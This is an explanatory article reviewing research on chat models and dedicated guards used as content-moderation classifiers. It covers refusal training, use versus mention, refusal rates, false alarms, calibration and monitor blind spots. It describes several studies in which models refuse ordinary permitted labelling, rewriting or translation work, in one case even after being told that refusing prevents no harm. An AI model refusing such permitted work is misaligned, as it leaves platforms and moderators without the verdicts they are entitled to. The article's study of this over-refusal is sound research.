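# How refusal and harmlessness training affects language models used as safety classifiers

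## Using a chat model to judge harmful content

Content moderation means deciding whether a text breaks a set of written rules, called a policy. Social platforms moderate posts, and AI chatbot companies moderate both users' requests and the chatbot's answers. Large language models do a growing share of this work. The model receives a text, usually with the policy, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Many of these models are chat models, which are general language models trained to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones.

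Refusal and harmlessness training is meant to limit what a model writes, whereas moderation requires a model to correctly classify what someone else wrote. Researchers have found that the training seems to interfere with classification in some cases, but that errors in other cases have different causes.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets and has not yet been trained to answer questions or decline them. Instruction training then gives it many examples of requests with good answers. Harmlessness training is any training meant to stop the model from producing harmful output, and refusal training is the part of it that teaches the model to decline certain requests.

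In its simplest form refusal training pairs harmful queries with refusals and mixes in harmless queries with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that the training minimises as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on harmful queries paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless queries paired with answers)

The loss measures how far the model is from the wanted response, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight on refusing. But a harmful query consists largely of harmless words. One example query asks for help with a fake testimonial video, and the model can come to associate its harmless phrases, "Can you help me" and "create a video", with refusing.

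To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training queries and keep the rest. Before refusal training, a Llama 3 model whose refusals had already been removed declined 4% of these cleaned-up queries. After training, it declined all of them with α at 1 and 71% with α at 0.2. The 71% fell to 45% when the queries were paraphrased more loosely. Because the comparison is between the same model before and after training, the added refusals come from the training. However, the training method is simple and the models are small, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial chat models.

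Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate 80,000 safe prompts that look toxic. An earlier test, XSTest, had 250 such prompts, all written by hand. Across 32 models, they found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

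Developers have since moved partly away from bare refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help, including partial help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research towards answers that give reasons or offer a safer alternative. In principle, training that focuses on output should make a model more suitable for moderation. The label "hateful" is a harmless output whatever text it describes, so a model trained to avoid harmful output should be less likely to refuse the task than one trained to refuse requests that look harmful.

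### Judging a slur and writing one

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) applies the distinction to online abuse. A post that calls Jews greedy uses a hateful claim. A reply that traces the claim to medieval stereotypes only mentions it, because the reply has to repeat the claim to reject it. Such replies are called counterspeech.

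A moderation request mentions harmful language without asking the model to use it. A model asked to write a post full of slurs would use them in its output, whereas a model asked whether a post is hateful receives the slurs as material to judge and outputs a label. Refusing to judge the post protects nobody, since the post already exists, and it leaves the platform without a verdict. A 2025 version of OpenAI's guidance for its models makes a similar allowance. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules allow a model to transform sensitive material such as gore when the user supplies it, but forbid this for sexual content involving minors.

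Models are nonetheless poor at distinguishing use from mention. Gligorić and colleagues collected harmful statements and the replies that experts or other users had written to them, then asked models to classify each text on its own as use or mention. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation for use. This confusion also led to moderation errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 5% of the other replies.

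Their other results suggest that harmlessness training is not the cause. A version of GPT-3.5 without training on human feedback flagged 26% of the replies to hate speech as hateful, while the chat version flagged 11%. The chat version also missed more of the real hate speech (22% against 13%), and the margins of error are wide. The toxicity score of Perspective, a conventional classifier that is not trained to refuse, flagged 20% of the replies. Classifiers can therefore react to words instead of how a writer uses them even without refusal training.

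### Three arrangements

A platform can write its policy into a prompt and ask an ordinary chat model whether content violates it. This needs no training and lets the platform change its policy quickly, but the model still has whatever tendencies its developer trained into it. Cui and colleagues used this method to screen their own prompts, taking the majority verdict of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tried Claude 3 Opus but dropped it because they found it overly conservative.

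In self-checking, a model judges the prompt it has just received or the answer it has just drafted. This is convenient because the same model both answers and checks, but if it fails to recognize a harmful request when it answers, it may fail again when it checks.

A guard is a model trained specifically to label prompts, answers or posts as safe or unsafe. One example is WildGuard, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained on 87,000 labelled examples and describe in *WILDGUARD*. It labels separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Refusal needs its own label because a harmless answer may or may not be a refusal. If a user asks how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, a model may explain or decline, and both answers are harmless. Special training does not guarantee a better moderator. Rao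 and colleagues found that the open guards available at the time performed much worse than a prompted GPT-4, especially on jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's refusals.

Guards and general models have also become less distinct. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes guards derived from the company's general gpt-oss models and meant to classify content against whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI also runs a more conventional moderation model that returns scores for a prompt or an answer.

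A monitor is anything that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Monitors include guards, prompted chat models, and probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) instead of the text itself.

### How a verdict is read

The straightforward method is to let the model generate a response and then search it for the label. The response may be just the label, a label within an explanation, or a refusal such as "I can't help with that".

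The other method never lets the model write freely. Before producing a token, a model assigns a score to every token it knows. A researcher can pick out the scores of the two label tokens, say u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", and ignore all the others. The formula that Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give for guards then comes down to:

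P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) takes its guard model's score from a single token, "safe" or "unsafe". This gives a probability, which is useful for setting a threshold, but it can't register a refusal. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on "I", the opening of "I can't help with that", 6% on "unsafe" and 4% on "safe". A reader would see a refusal, but the formula counts only the two labels and returns "unsafe" with 60% confidence.

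In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for such gaps by giving six chat models survey questions on public issues and comparing each model's most likely option token with the answer it went on to write. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two disagreed in as many as 66% of cases, and the model refused up to 51% of the questions in text. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of a standard exam, although an answer could still be read from its token probabilities. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch, which fell to 13% on survey questions in the 70-billion-parameter version.

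Asking for only a label can itself make a chat model less likely to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) posed exam questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security both as open questions and as multiple choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and under 2% of other answers, so its probability as the first token is a proxy for refusal. On questions that the model mostly refused in open form, this probability stayed near 0.5 when the answer options were listed, but fell to about 0.05 when the prompt also told the model to reply with only a letter. Disabling the ten internal components that contribute most to producing a letter restored a little of the refusal in Llama, but not in Qwen3 8B, the other model tested.

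This result comes from two small models and from exam questions rather than posts, but it still bears on how to read moderation studies. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) had chat models return (A) for flag or (B) for pass in a fixed format, and all but 2 of 8,388 outputs contained a usable verdict. The fixed format works well for a benchmark, but the results can't show how often the same models would decline if they could write freely.

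### Measuring the errors

Four ratios describe a moderator's mistakes:

- false alarm rate = flagged harmless items / all harmless items
- miss rate = unflagged harmful items / all harmful items
- recall = flagged harmful items / all harmful items = 1 − miss rate
- precision = flagged harmful items / all flagged items

Over-flagging, or labelling harmless content as harmful, produces a high false alarm rate. It isn't necessarily tied to general caution or to one kind of model. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B, which is also instruction-trained, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones.

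Precision depends heavily on how common harmful content is. A moderator with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has a precision of 89% on a test set that is half harmful, as Hu's sets roughly are. On a stream of posts where 2% are harmful, its precision is 14%, because the harmless posts that can trigger false alarms far outnumber the harmful ones.

Calibration is a matter of confidence. A moderator is well calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. To measure this, Liu and colleagues sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

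ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of verdicts in a bin, and N is the total number of verdicts. A perfect score is zero. Among the guards they tested, the lowest average error on prompts was 14%, and most guards they examined closely gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. A model with a low calibration error can still be a poor moderator. OLMo had the lowest error of the five models that Hu ranked, but it missed more than half of the harmful items. The measure also doesn't capture refusals when the confidence comes from two label tokens, because those two probabilities always add up to one.

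### What to do with a refusal

None of these ratios accounts for a model that declines to judge. The evaluator has to decide how to count refusals, and that choice can affect the score more than the model's skill does. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be.

Of 10,000 posts, 200 are harmful. The model refuses to judge 80 of the harmful posts and 490 of the harmless ones, so it judges 120 harmful and 9,310 harmless posts. It catches 96 of those 120 harmful posts and misses the other 24 (20%). It also wrongly flags 931 of the 9,310 harmless posts (10%).

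| Refusals count as | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 176 of 200 | 1,421 of 9,800 | 88% | 11% | 14.5% |
| Passes | 96 of 200 | 931 of 9,800 | 48% | 9% | 9.5% |
| Nothing (dropped) | 96 of 120 | 931 of 9,310 | 80% | 9% | 10% |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Recall is 88% if the platform blocks every post the model does not clear, but 48% if it blocks only posts for which the output contains the word "unsafe". In the second case, more than half of the harmful posts stay up.

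Dropping the refusals gives 80%, but only for the posts the model judged. Researchers sometimes have good reason to drop refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which had models edit people's social media posts, removed refusals before analysis because they were not edits and would have biased the results. In the moderation example, however, dropping refusals would discard 40% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones.

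Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, doesn't help decide whether to count refusals as flags or as passes. It is higher when they count as passes (90%) than when they count as flags (86%), even though counting them as passes lets more harm through. A moderator that passed every post would score 98%.

A refusal is also evidence that a post is harmful. In the example, 14% of the refused posts are harmful, compared with 9% of the flagged posts and 2% of all posts, so sending the 570 refused posts to human reviewers would be a sensible use of their time.

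### Three possible effects

Harmlessness training could affect a moderator's work in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

A refusal to label a post is the easiest effect to see, as long as someone reads the generated text. If a model refuses to label a post that an otherwise similar model without refusal training will label, the training is probably the cause.

The cause of over-flagging is harder to identify. A model may have learned from refusal training to treat certain words as dangerous. It may equally be confusing the mention of harmful language with its use, applying a broader policy than the test uses, or favouring option A in a test where A means "flag". Any of these can produce a high false alarm rate, so the rate alone does not distinguish between them.

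Shared blind spots are harmful requests that the model would answer and also fails to flag. How much these two kinds of error overlap matters more than the miss rate. If a chat model answers 10% of harmful requests and its monitor misses 10%, 1% get past both when the errors are independent, but 10% do when the errors fall on the same requests.

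## Chat models that decline to label, rewrite or translate offensive text

One of the clearest early examples of a chat model declining to moderate is Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family. In *Please note that I'm just an AI*, Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024) asked sixteen models whether social media posts were offensive, using three wordings of the question. The posts came from the Social Bias Frames corpus, which draws on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites and has three human ratings per post. The main test set had 2,407 offensive and 1,940 inoffensive posts. Another 182 posts tested the models on microaggressions, subtler slights against a group.

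A program searched each answer for phrases that meant "offensive" or "not offensive", and the researchers then sorted the answers that gave no clear verdict. Some of these were refusals. Others repeated the post, gave both verdicts, or said that the post was only hypothetical.

The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 refused about 48% of the time on average, ranging from 34% to 63% depending on the wording. Including other kinds of failure, nearly 80% of its answers had no usable verdict. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each failed to answer only once.

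The missing answers explain most of the 13B model's poor score. When it called a post in the main set offensive, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the 70B version. But it correctly labelled only 16% of the offensive posts, compared with 53% for the 70B version. It may have answered mainly the easier posts, so the 79% could overstate its accuracy.

Dönmez and colleagues concluded that in many of these refusals the model had failed to tell a question about offensive text from an offensive request. For example, it declined on the grounds that the question contained profanity. This is the same confusion of use and mention, but here the model gives no verdict instead of a wrong one. The model gave even more failed answers on posts with profanity than on other posts, which fits this explanation.

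The 48% probably includes some answers that were not refusals. The category also covers the disclaimer in the paper's title that the model is just an AI without opinions and aims to give a neutral assessment. This disclaimer reads like the opening of a verdict. Other sample answers in the paper break off mid-sentence, so a longer output limit might have produced more verdicts.

It is also unclear why the 13B version of Llama 2 stood out, since the 7B and 70B versions refused rarely after broadly the same safety training. The test included no base models, so it can't separate the effect of refusal training from that of other instruction training. Falcon 40B, which the researchers list as trained on instructions only, refused about 10% of the time with some wordings and never with others. A low refusal rate didn't guarantee good moderation, as the 7B version of Llama 2 recognised only 19% of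 the offensive posts in the main set.

### Rewriting hate speech politely

Detoxification means rewriting an abusive text to remove the abuse but keep the meaning. A platform might use it to suggest more civil wording to a user. Unlike labelling, it requires the model to produce a version of the offensive text, which is closer to what refusal training is meant to prevent.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models a one-line instruction to detoxify a text and preserve its meaning. They used about 47,000 English posts from three collections and removed the neutral ones first. They counted every refusal as false because the instruction is legitimate however offensive the post is.

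Refusal rates depended heavily on the collection:

- On ParaDetox, they ran from 3.7% for Mixtral to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B.
- On the Davidson collection, they ran from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for Mistral.
- On HateXplain, several models refused around 20% or more, and Mixtral refused 32.5%.

Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on one collection and the highest on another, so a model's refusal rate on one set of posts is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Im and colleagues suspect that HateXplain triggers more refusals because its posts name many social groups.

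Their broad definition of refusal includes answers that rewrite the post but add a moral lecture. Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, classified the answers. It agreed with one human annotator on 83.5% of a 200-item sample, while two humans agreed with each other on 94.5%. Classification errors matter most for the lowest refusal rates, where a few errors per hundred answers could account for much of the total.

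To find out which targets raise the refusal rate, the researchers computed a ratio for each kind of group:

bias ratio = (the group's share of refused posts) / (the group's share of all posts)

A ratio of 1 means models refuse posts about the group as often as they refuse posts in general. The average ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. If a model refuses 10% of all posts, a ratio of 1.63 means it refuses roughly 16% of those about nationality. People attacked for their nationality or religion would get less help from the tool than others.

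For almost all the models, the refused posts were also more toxic than average. The ratio doesn't adjust for toxicity, so it doesn't show that mentioning a nationality causes refusals. Swear words are a less likely explanation, at least on HateXplain, where only about 20% of the refused posts contained any.

The researchers also tested five of the models in other languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so language may not be the only cause of the difference. Im and colleagues think the Chinese rate is probably low because the model fails to recognise harmful Chinese text, since developers concentrate safety training on English.

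Rewriting the posts in Chinese reduced refusals. Qwen-MT, a translation model, translated each English post into Chinese, GPT-4o mini rewrote it in Chinese, and the result was translated back into English. On HateXplain, this cut the refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%, or from about 1,400 posts to about 130 in a collection of 12,000. GPT-4o mini had evidently been refusing for some reason other than lack of ability.

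However, translating twice can lose slang and tone. The final texts scored 0.35 for similarity to the originals, where identical texts score 1, but this is hard to interpret because a good rewrite should change the wording. The remedy is also riskier for labelling than for rewriting. If it works because models are worse at recognising abuse in Chinese, a model that labelled posts in Chinese would refuse less often but might also miss more abuse.

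### Translating posts before judging them

Many languages lack a trained toxicity classifier, so a platform can moderate posts by translating them into English and classifying the translation. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Meta researchers tested this approach in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 comparisons, the best translation pipeline beat the best available classifier that had not been trained on similar data.

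When the translator is a chat model, it may refuse to translate the most offensive posts, so the classifier never receives them. A pipeline that passes on the refusal as though it were the translation could make this worse, because the classifier will probably rate a sentence such as "I can't translate this" as harmless, and the original post would then get through.

The Meta researchers measured refusals by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and then fine-tuned it on TowerBlocks, a collection of translation examples. Refusals fell in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the texts that the original model had refused in five languages, and the fine-tuned model had translated all of them.

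The annotators also found that only 40% of the outputs the automatic detector had flagged as refusals in the Levantine Arabic sample were real refusals, so the measured refusal rate there was too high. In the German and Thai samples, every flagged output was a real refusal.

After fine-tuning, the pipeline separated toxic from harmless posts better in 11 of the 17 languages. The gains were mostly in languages with plenty of text online, and detection sometimes got worse in the others. Fine-tuning changes translation quality as well as how often the model refuses, so fewer refusals may explain only part of the gain. The comparison does show that fine-tuning a chat model for a narrow task can remove refusals without a special prompt.

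In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) count it as a failure when a model completes a task such as translation on harmful text, rather than when it refuses. They point out that a professional code requires human translators to turn down texts that could harm the public. They tested nine models on nine ordinary tasks, including translating, summarising and polishing, using 1,357 harmful texts, and checked the results with OpenAI's moderation model.

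Translation led to harmful output 51% of the time on average. Across all nine tasks, the rate was 4% for Llama 3 8B, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 39% for Gemini 3 Pro, so recent models often do process harmful text. The other 64% of GPT-5.2's answers counted as harmless, either because the model refused or because it softened the text or drew little from it. Hateful texts produced harmful output in fewer than one of the nine tasks on average, while texts with graphic violence did so in almost five. Models seem to restrict their output most on hateful text, which hate speech moderators need them to process.

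Whether a refusal is useful depends on who receives the output. Translating weapon instructions for a user can make the instructions available to new readers. A translation that goes only to a classifier doesn't spread them, and a label doesn't contain them at all. A bare request to translate a text looks the same in both cases, which is a reason to state the purpose in the prompt or to use a dedicated translation model.

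### Filters outside the model

An API, the interface that lets other software call a model, sometimes blocks a request before the model can answer. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT through both their websites and their APIs. They then asked language models to judge which version of each answer was more heavily moderated. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was meant to be a third judge, but its API blocked every attempt, citing safety reasons, even though it had returned answers to the 100 statements earlier in the study.

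This could be a refusal by Gemini or a block by a filter that Google runs around it. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the difference. A filter deletes the response and returns a code with the reason, but gives the model no feedback. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, usually with the code for a normal ending. Google's *Safety settings* lists further error codes for blocked requests, including one for suspected jailbreaks.

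The failure was total and was described as automatic, which suggests a filter. But according to Google's current documentation, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. That leaves the built-in protections, which users can't switch off. These cover matters such as child safety, so it would be odd for them to block every comparison. Lipphardt and colleagues give no error code, so the cause is uncertain. The case shows that a provider can make a model unusable as a judge, but it isn't good evidence that Gemini's own training made it refuse.

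A platform gets no verdict whether a provider's filter blocks the text or the model itself refuses, but the remedies differ. The platform may be able to switch off the filter or change provider, whereas the model's own refusals call for a different prompt, more training or another model. Researchers therefore need to record which of the two occurred. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counted a block by Microsoft's Azure service as a refusal but marked it as the provider's.

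Researchers can easily infer a filter from too little evidence. For example, in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to classify memes as hateful or not, and it refused 144 of 487. When they resubmitted those 144 images without the captions, the model refused half of them again. They attributed the other half of the original refusals to the text, and concluded from this that separate image and text filters act before the model can consider a meme as a whole.

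The experiment doesn't establish this. It didn't test the captions alone, so a refusal that depended on the combination of image and caption would still have been counted in the text group. The refusals were also ordinary apologies, which the model itself could have written after considering the whole meme.

### Whether newer models still refuse to label

Some newer models still decline to classify content. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, GPT-5 refused 261 items, or 22% of the test set. Most other models refused very few. When the researchers used a framework that presents the task as judging existing content instead of generating new content, GPT-5's refusals fell to 6.5%. This supports the diagnosis that Dönmez and colleagues made for Llama 2, although the framework may also have helped in other ways.

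The highest recent rates come from biology. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked models to screen 100 genetic or protein sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 harmless ones. DeepSeek-v4-flash never refused. Three Claude models behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Sequences left to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 200 |
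| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 111 |

Any error rate for Opus 4.8 covers only the sequences it screened, and only 29 of those stood in for toxins. Its refusals were informative, since 80% of them were for toxin stand-ins. Sonnet 5's refusals were less informative, with 61% for toxin stand-ins. These rates may not apply to offensive posts, because developers tend to restrict biology requests more strictly than rude language. But they show that a newer or larger model doesn't necessarily refuse fewer classification requests.

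Models also sometimes refuse when researchers use them to grade other models. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 served as a second judge of whether 270 responses were refusals. Some of its judgements failed for safety reasons, so its 95% agreement with the first judge excludes those responses. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to label some items, even though the prompt explained that the text already existed and that refusing to label it would prevent no harm.

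None of these studies reports how often the newest models refuse Dönmez and colleagues' task of labelling ordinary text posts in free form. The evidence from memes, biology and grading shows that refusals still occur, but not how common they are in everyday moderation.

### How forced choices hide refusals

Much of the evidence on moderation comes from tests that give the model little or no opportunity to refuse, because they either require a single-letter answer, as Hu's did, or compare the probabilities of two label tokens.

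If Dönmez and colleagues had used label probabilities, they would have got a verdict from Llama 2 13B on every post, and its refusals would not have appeared in the results. A platform that read those results and then asked the model to explain its decisions would have discovered the refusals only after deployment, because the model can decline to explain.

Forcing the model to choose from a fixed set of labels is a possible remedy for platforms that need only a label. It works only if the labels are accurate on posts that the model would otherwise refuse. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same posts in both formats and measuring its forced-choice accuracy on those it refuses in free form. High accuracy would mean that the model could classify the posts even though it refused them. Accuracy near chance would mean that the forced format had replaced refusals, which the platform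 can see, with wrong labels that it can't distinguish from correct ones.

Rewriting and translation require free-text output, so the same workaround is not available. This may be one reason refusals are easier to find in those tasks. Another may be that the output has to keep some of the offensive content.

Scoring can hide refusals even when the model writes freely. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines a bias test that scores the ratings a model gives. A refusal contains no rating, so it is left out of the score. All 154 refusals confirmed by hand came from Llama 3.1, and none came from Gemma 3 or Mistral. Comparing the three models' ratings would therefore miss this difference.

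In their meme study, Selvanayagam and Kurti report scores for the 343 memes that GPT-4o mini classified. They describe their results table as excluding refusals, but its four cells add up to 487, the total with refusals included. A rule in their appendix codes refusals as "hateful". If they applied it to this table, 144 of the 217 "hateful" verdicts were refusals, and much of the model's apparent 90% recall could come from memes it did not classify.

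## False alarms on harmless text: chat models and dedicated guards compared

When a fixed answer format prevents a model from refusing, its remaining errors are wrong verdicts. If a moderation model over-flags, the platform either removes posts that broke no rule or pays people to check them. Harmlessness training is an obvious possible cause of over-flagging, but isolating its effect requires testing many models on the same texts under the same conditions.

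### Seven test sets and one prompt

Hu built Safety-Flag for this kind of comparison. It takes about 200 items from each of seven existing test sets:

- BeaverTails has pairs of prompts and answers, sorted into 14 kinds of harm.
- XSTest has safe prompts that look dangerous, with unsafe prompts for contrast.
- Ethics has short descriptions of moral and immoral actions.
- WildGuard has prompts to a chatbot, including jailbreaks.
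- Aegis has users' prompts and exchanges with a chatbot.
- ToxiChat has dialogues from Reddit.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, many of them hostile without using a slur.

About half the items in each set are harmful, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. Every chat model gets the same instruction to choose (A) to flag the item or (B) to pass it, and to state its confidence from 1 to 10.

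Hu kept the original labels, although the seven sets define harm differently. In Ethics, for example, an immoral action counts as harmful even if describing it would not break any platform's rules. As a check, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 items. Their agreement with the original labels, corrected for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87, where 1 is perfect. On the Aegis items, though, they agreed much more with each other (0.91) than with the labels (0.68 and 0.61), so some of the models' apparent mistakes on Aegis may be due to wrong labels.

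These are the average results over all seven sets:

| Chat model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% | 85% |

Llama's accuracy is barely better than guessing. It flagged a ToxiGen sentence written as if by someone describing how hard and freeing it was to come out to their parents. OLMo made the opposite mistake when it passed a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

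Whether a model tends to miss harmful text or flag harmless text also depends on the dataset, so a single label such as "over-cautious" doesn't fit OLMo or Mistral. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails, but on Aegis it missed 21% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless ones. Mistral over-flagged on most of the sets, but on BeaverTails it missed 38% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones.

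### Swapping the answer letters

To check whether the models simply favour option (A), Hu reran four of them on XSTest, Ethics and WildGuard with the letters exchanged, so that (B) meant "flag". Averaging Hu's results over the three sets gives:

| Chat model | False alarms, (A) flags | False alarms, (B) flags | Misses, (A) flags | Misses, (B) flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 37% | 7% | 11% |
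| OLMo 2 7B | 6% | 36% | 43% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 8% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 14% | 25% | 20% |

With the letters swapped, the model that had flagged almost everything and the model that had missed half of the harm had nearly the same average error rates. The rates still varied from set to set. OLMo, for example, now flagged 73% of the harmless items in Ethics but only 5% of those in XSTest.

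Hu concludes that Gemma and OLMo are biased towards one answer position, because only these two switched between mostly over-flagging and mostly under-flagging. Llama did not switch, but its false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On WildGuard both of its error rates fell, so the original format had simply made it less accurate. Rewording the instruction without changing the letters also cut Llama's XSTest rate, to 49%.

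Averaging the two letter orders cancels much of any fixed preference for one letter. On these three sets, Llama then has a false-alarm rate of 63% and a miss rate of 9%, while OLMo has rates of 21% and 28%. Llama still flags far too much harmless text, but OLMo's errors become fairly balanced. Part of the contrast between the two models therefore comes from the form of the question, and harmlessness training isn't needed to explain that part.

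### Confidence in false alarms

All six open chat models in Safety-Flag were overconfident. On average they put 94% probability on their verdicts but were right 74% of the time. The expected calibration error was about 13% for OLMo and Qwen2.5 32B and 37% for Llama. Llama's calibration error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so it was usually very confident when it raised a false alarm.

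A standard correction, temperature scaling, shrinks all of a model's confidence scores by a common factor. Let z be the logarithm of P(flag) / P(pass). The corrected probability is then:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Hu fitted T separately for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. For Llama, T was about 9, which turns a confidence of 99% into 62%. This reduced its calibration error from 37% to 12%. But dividing z by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so every verdict stays the same and Llama still flags 85% of the harmless items. To lower that rate, a platform would have to require a higher probability before flagging an item, and would then miss more harmful items.

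Confidence scores can also be used to choose which items go to human reviewers. If people check the half of the items on which the model is least confident, the error rate on the other half is 8% for Gemma, 33% for Llama and 25% for OLMo, compared with 17%, 46% and 32% on all items. The proportional drop is smaller for Llama and OLMo, the two models that make the most mistakes.

### A version of Llama that reasons first

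Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason before it answers. Its false alarm rate was 16.5%, compared with 85% for the ordinary chat version. It missed more harmful items (21% against 8%), but its accuracy was higher (82% against 54%) and its calibration error was lower, at 11%.

This model has different weights from the ordinary Llama, and unlike the ordinary Llama, it wrote out its reasoning before choosing a letter. Either change could explain the improvement. Reasoning might help the model reach a verdict before it picks a letter, which would weaken a preference for (A). The extra training might have changed what the model learned about harmful content. Running the ordinary Llama with reasoning and the distilled one without it would show how much each change contributes.

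### Four guards on the same items

Hu gave the same items to four guards, using each guard's own input format and policy. The comparison leaves out Ethics because guards are not meant to judge whether an action is moral.

| Moderator | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six chat models | 33% | 18% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 34.5% | 16% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 9% |
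| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50.2% | 18% |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 8% |

Llama's extreme result raises the chat models' average false alarm rate on these six sets. Without Llama, the average would be about 23%, still higher than any guard's rate. One chat model, OLMo, had a rate of 11%, lower than WildGuard's and Aegis's, but it missed half of the harmful items.

A moderator can get a low false alarm rate by flagging very little, so it is fairer to compare moderators that miss a similar share of harmful items. On these six sets, the chat model Qwen2.5 32B missed 9% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones. WildGuard, a much smaller dedicated guard, missed 11% and wrongly flagged 13%. The guard ShieldGemma and the chat model OLMo both missed about half of the harmful items, but ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones and OLMo 11%. In both pairs, the guard raised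 fewer false alarms.

WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage here because each guard's training data overlap with the test set of the same name. The overlap affects only one of the six sets for each guard, so it could explain some of WildGuard's lead over Qwen, but probably not all of it.

### What a guard's policy leaves out

ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails has 14. When ShieldGemma passes a harmful item outside those four types, Safety-Flag counts a miss, even though the guard applied its own policy correctly. Its average miss rate of 50.2% therefore includes harm its policy doesn't cover as well as harm it failed to recognise. A platform that cares only about the four types might find ShieldGemma much more reliable than the average suggests, but one that needs broad coverage would let a lot of harm through if it relied on ShieldGemma.

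Writing a longer policy into the prompt doesn't always solve this. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that ShieldGemma's label scores became much worse when the prompt combined several safety instructions. The researchers instead fine-tuned another model, Phi-4, on the combined instructions.

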